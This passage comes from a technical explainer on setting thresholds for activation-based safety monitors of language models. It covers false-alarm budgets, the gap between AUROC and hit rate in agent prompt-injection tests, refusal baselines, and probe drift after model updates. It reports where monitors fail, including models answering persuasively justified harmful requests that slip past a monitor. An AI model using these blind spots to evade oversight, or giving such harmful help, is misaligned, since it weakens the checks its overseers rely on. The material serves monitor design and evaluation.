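For a 5% budget, $0.95^{58}$ is 0.051 and $0.95^{59}$ is 0.048, so 95% confidence takes 59 benign units.

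| Budget $\alpha$ | Benign units for 95% confidence | Benign units for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Certifying a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ at 95% confidence takes at least roughly $3/\alpha$ benign requests. In the earlier base-rate example, the false-alarm rate had to be about 0.008% for half the alarms to be real. Certifying that rate would take about 37,400 benign requests.

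An operator with only the minimum sample misses more hazards, because the highest score is usually a much stricter threshold than the budget requires. The next table assumes Gaussian scores with a $d'$ of 3.16, a budget of 1% and 95% confidence.

| Held-out benign units | Threshold | Median false-alarm rate | Hit rate at that false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.23% | 63% |
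| 3,000 | 21st highest | 0.69% | 76% |
| 30,000 | 272nd highest | 0.91% | 79% |
| Unlimited | Exact | 1% | 80% |

The guarantee depends on what counts as a unit. If one alarm covers a whole conversation, 59 tokens from the same conversation count as one unit. If the monitor can raise a false alarm at several points in a unit, the operator should record the unit's highest score. The held-out units must also be separate from the training data, since a fitted direction tends to separate its training examples better than new ones.

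Mislabelled units can make the rule too strict. Suppose an operator takes 2,995 requests from ordinary traffic, assumes they are all benign, and uses the highest score as the threshold for a 0.1% budget. If one request in 10,000 is hazardous, the sample has a 26% chance of containing at least one, whose score could push the threshold far above the benign scores. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for label errors by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold.

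### Using a Gaussian model instead

Sometimes there are too few examples for an order statistic. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, mention a lung-cancer dataset with 31 patients in the class whose errors they want to limit, about half of the 59 they would need. A parametric threshold avoids this minimum by assuming that the scores are Gaussian. For an estimated Fisher direction $\hat w$, the correct threshold is then

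$$\hat w^\top\mu_0 + z\sqrt{\hat w^\top\Sigma\hat w}.$$

The designer doesn't know $\mu_0$ or $\Sigma$. Replacing them with estimates from the training data makes the threshold too low, for two reasons that Wang and colleagues work out. The direction fits the training examples, so their scores vary less than new scores do. With $p$ coordinates and $n$ examples, the apparent standard deviation is about $1-p/n$ times the true one. The average benign training score is also too low, by about

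$$\frac{p/n_0}{1-p/n},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of benign examples.

These errors can be large. With 4,096 coordinates, 4,096 examples of each class and $\Delta$ = 3.16, the standard deviation estimated from the training scores is 4.9 instead of the true 9.8, and the estimated benign mean is 2 units too low. A threshold set from these estimates to give a 1% false-alarm rate would give about 17%.

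Wang and colleagues' classifier, eLDA, corrects both errors and adds a safety margin for the remaining uncertainty. It sets no examples aside for the threshold, so it can use all of them to fit the direction. Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two round Gaussian classes in three dimensions, with 50 examples each and means about 2.1 standard deviations apart. The false-positive budget is 5%, to be met with 90% confidence. Setting the threshold with an order statistic would take 45 of the 50 benign examples, leaving five to fit the direction.

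They therefore compare eLDA with a classifier from Tong, Xia and colleagues that also assumes Gaussian scores but sets aside some benign examples. On average, eLDA caught 55% of the target class with a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, while the other classifier caught 24% with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. A designer who knew the true means and covariance could catch 67% without exceeding the allowed false-alarm rate.

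The older classifier is so cautious partly because it replaces the variance of the score with an upper bound, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance times the squared length of the weights. This bound would be useless for strongly anisotropic activations. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, the Fisher score has a standard deviation of 3.16, but the bound gives 30. At a 1% budget, the threshold would be about 70 units above the benign mean, while the hazardous mean is only 10 units above the benign mean.

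eLDA avoids that bound, but it needs more examples than coordinates and a substantial share of examples from each class, which a monitor for a rare hazard seldom has. It also relies on Gaussian tails, which can badly understate false alarms at small budgets. Since benign traffic is usually plentiful, an order statistic is the safer choice for most monitors. The parametric threshold makes more sense after the designer has reduced the activations to a few dimensions and has only a few dozen benign units.

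### High AUROC and few alarms

A valid threshold limits false alarms, but the monitor may still miss most hazards. AUROC cannot settle how many it catches, because most of the area under the curve comes from false-alarm rates that an operator would never accept. Gao tested this by setting thresholds with the order-statistic rule, at 95% confidence, in four settings. The results for monitors that use only activations were:

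| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Benign units for the threshold | AUROC | False alarms and hits, 5% budget | False alarms and hits, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | The input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.94 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| LASR | The model will refuse | 372 | 0.93 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | An agent will follow a planted instruction | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
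| ST-WebAgentBench | A browser agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao distinguishes three causes of failure, all of which occur in these four settings. There may be too few benign units to certify a threshold, the high benign scores may overlap with the hazardous ones, or the data may change between setting the threshold and using it.

ST-WebAgentBench has only 23 benign task templates, fewer than the 29 needed to certify a 10% false-alarm budget. With 23, no budget below about 12% can be certified, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

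LASR has enough benign units, so its main problem is the overlap between benign and refusal scores. At the 5% false-alarm budget, removing the safety margin from the threshold would have raised the share of refusals caught from 72% to 75%, so more benign data would have helped only a little. Some requests in the LASR test set also appear in the training set, but the hit rate was still 71% on the 762 that do not. On Models Under Pressure, the small sample probably matters more. The threshold for the 5% budget is the highest of 69 benign scores, and the false-alarm rate was only 1.0%, so most of the budget went unused.

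In AgentDojo, the benign cases used to set the thresholds involved different user tasks from those in the test. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm budget produced rates of 18.7% for the activation monitor and 20.0% for both a text-based monitor and a combination of the two monitors. If both sets of benign cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have had a probability of about 0.2%. False-alarm rates also varied between kinds of task. At the 5% threshold, the text-based monitor had a rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack.

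The most striking gap between AUROC and hit rate is in the earlier AgentDojo result for averaged activations. That monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold and only four at the 10% threshold. With so few cases, zero detections are compatible with a true hit rate of up to about 9%, but even that would be poor for a monitor with such a high AUROC.

A designer who compares monitors by AUROC can also pick the wrong one. On LASR, Gao retrained a monitor to do well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its hit rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory test on data Gao had already examined. A similar attempt for a 5% limit reduced the hit rate from 72% to 57%.

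Adding activations to a text-based monitor raised the hit rate at the 5% budget from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR, but made no improvement on AgentDojo at either budget. A model computes its activations from the text, so in principle a perfect text classifier could always do as well. The practical value of activations therefore depends on whether they make the hazard easier to detect with limited data and computation.

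### Comparing monitors with the model's own refusals

A model that refuses harmful requests already acts as a detector, with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, use refusal as the baseline for 38 activation monitors on each of 15 open models. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged as many benign prompts as the model refused. At equal false-alarm rates, any difference in hit rate comes from how the prompts are ranked, not from a looser threshold.

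The monitors were tested on 2,248 requests, reworded so that harmful ones looked less harmful and many benign ones looked more harmful. Refusal had a median false-alarm rate of 4.5% and a median hit rate of 32%. All the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on prompts similar to their training data, so that test could not distinguish between them, but they differed greatly on the reworded prompts.

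Latent Guard, an existing monitor, scores a prompt by whether its activation points more toward the average harmful activation or the average harmless one. It caught 23% of harmful prompts, fewer than refusal did, when it used the activation at the last token of the user's instruction, and 44% when it used the one at the last token before the model's reply.

The higher figure may not reflect a better judgment of harm. Just before replying, the activations also contain the model's plan to answer or refuse. To tell the two apart, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. Within this set, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which model A's monitor identifies the prompts that A refused, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for model B. They compute

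$$\Pi = \pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1.$$

If the two monitors' scores were identical and depended only on the request, $\Pi$ would be zero, because any ranking that matched A's refusals would mismatch B's to the same degree. A positive value means the monitors' scores tend to follow their own models' decisions.

$\Pi$ was 0.42 for Latent Guard just before the reply, close to the 0.49 obtained by directly estimating the probability that the reply begins with a refusal. It was between 0.05 and 0.15 for all the monitors at the end of the instruction. Every monitor with $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 beat refusal, with median gains of 4 to 10 percentage points, while those with $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points. The gain in hits was therefore larger for monitors that more closely tracked the model's decision to refuse.

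The researchers identified refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases, and this also accounts for part of the gain. When they audited 135 replies that the search had counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals worded differently. A monitor that detects these near-refusals records the model's behaviour more accurately, but it offers little protection against a request the model will answer. Each of three models the researchers examined answered hundreds of harmful requests that came with a persuasive justification and passed Latent Guard at both positions.

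Llama Guard 3, a separately trained text classifier, caught 40% of the harmful prompts. It is more independent of the monitored model but missed the same persuasive requests. A linear probe at the end of the instruction, trained on 2,000 examples per class, caught about 32%, no better than a classifier trained on sentence embeddings of the same prompts. The study covers only simple monitors at two token positions, so a monitor that combines evidence from several positions might do better.

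The choice of benign prompts affected the results as much as the choice of monitor. With the threshold set using only harmless requests that contain alarming words, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did. But at that threshold it flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 4% for refusal. With the threshold set using the jailbreak-style requests, the probe caught 8 points fewer harmful prompts than refusal. An operator who calibrates on the wrong kind of benign traffic could easily misjudge which detector is better. About 24 flagged benign prompts determined each threshold, so sampling error alone is roughly 20% of the false-alarm rate.

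### Carrying a probe to a successor model

The data can also change because the model changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were a reasoning model, distilled by fine-tuning the base model on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the developer's chat model. The training prompts came from XSTest, in which safe requests contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

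The probes still ranked the prompts about as well as before, even though the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Their AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second dataset, OR-Bench. If the classes were round Gaussian clouds, a rotation of 30 degrees would leave 87% of the separation and lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

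At the default threshold, where the probe gives a 50% probability of harm, probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, while the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. AUROC can stay the same despite such a change because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. For a Gaussian monitor with a $d'$ of 2 and a threshold set for 1% false alarms, raising all scores by one standard deviation increases the false-alarm rate to about 9%, while AUROC stays at 0.92.

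The thresholds also became unreliable when the prompts changed but the model did not. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. On the same base models, it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which received lower scores.

A probe can also rank examples less accurately after its model is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after 12 kinds of update, covering 2,520 combinations of model, update, hazard, layer and training sample. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones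 were the most stable.

Hit rates at a low false-alarm rate fell much more than AUROC did. For probes that detect harmful prompts, the median change was −0.024 in AUROC and −10 percentage points in the hit rate at 1% false alarms. For high-stakes prompts, the changes were −0.014 and −12 points. These hit rates are imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 benign prompts, so the threshold for 1% false alarms depends on the one or two highest benign scores. By the order-statistic rule, certifying a 1% false-alarm budget takes about 300 benign units.

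The information usually remained in the updated models. Probes that Duan retrained on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labels, fixed all 111 failed probes in a targeted test. An operator should therefore test a monitor after every fine-tuning run, but may not need to collect a new labelled dataset each time.

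### What whitening can change

Whitening can reduce the overlap between benign and hazardous scores if the old direction gave too much weight to noisy coordinates and the covariance estimate is good enough. Mishra and colleagues report a possible example. With 2,000 training examples per class, Latent Guard caught 24% of harmful prompts at the end of the instruction. A version that rescaled each coordinate by its standard deviation and left out the first quarter of the layers caught 30%. This rescaling is a form of whitening that ignores correlations between coordinates, but the change of layers could explain some or all of the gain. Gao did not test whether a different covariance correction would have reduced the overlap on LASR.

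Even a perfectly estimated Fisher direction can't raise $d'$ above $\Delta$. If the classes still overlap too much, the designer needs a better layer, more tokens or a different kind of evidence.

A shortage of benign units is a separate problem, because the minimum sample depends only on the budget and the confidence level. Whitening can worsen the shortage, since the covariance estimate and the threshold both draw on the same supply of benign data. A designer with 5,000 benign requests who sets aside 2,995 to certify a 0.1% budget has 2,005 left for estimating the covariance of 4,096 coordinates. With fewer requests than coordinates, the estimate needs a ridge or another form of shrinkage.

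Whitening does not protect a threshold when the data change. It may reduce the effect of a change in noisy directions, but it increases the effect of one in quiet directions. A more direct remedy is to reset the threshold using recent traffic, which can bring false alarms back within the budget without new labels. When hazards are rare, nearly all of that traffic is benign, and any unnoticed hazards tend to make the new threshold too high.

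Measuring how many hazards the monitor still catches requires labelled hazards from the new conditions. If the true hit rate is about 80%, estimating it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes roughly 250 independent hazards. With the 38 positive cases in Gao's AgentDojo test, the margin would be about 13 points.
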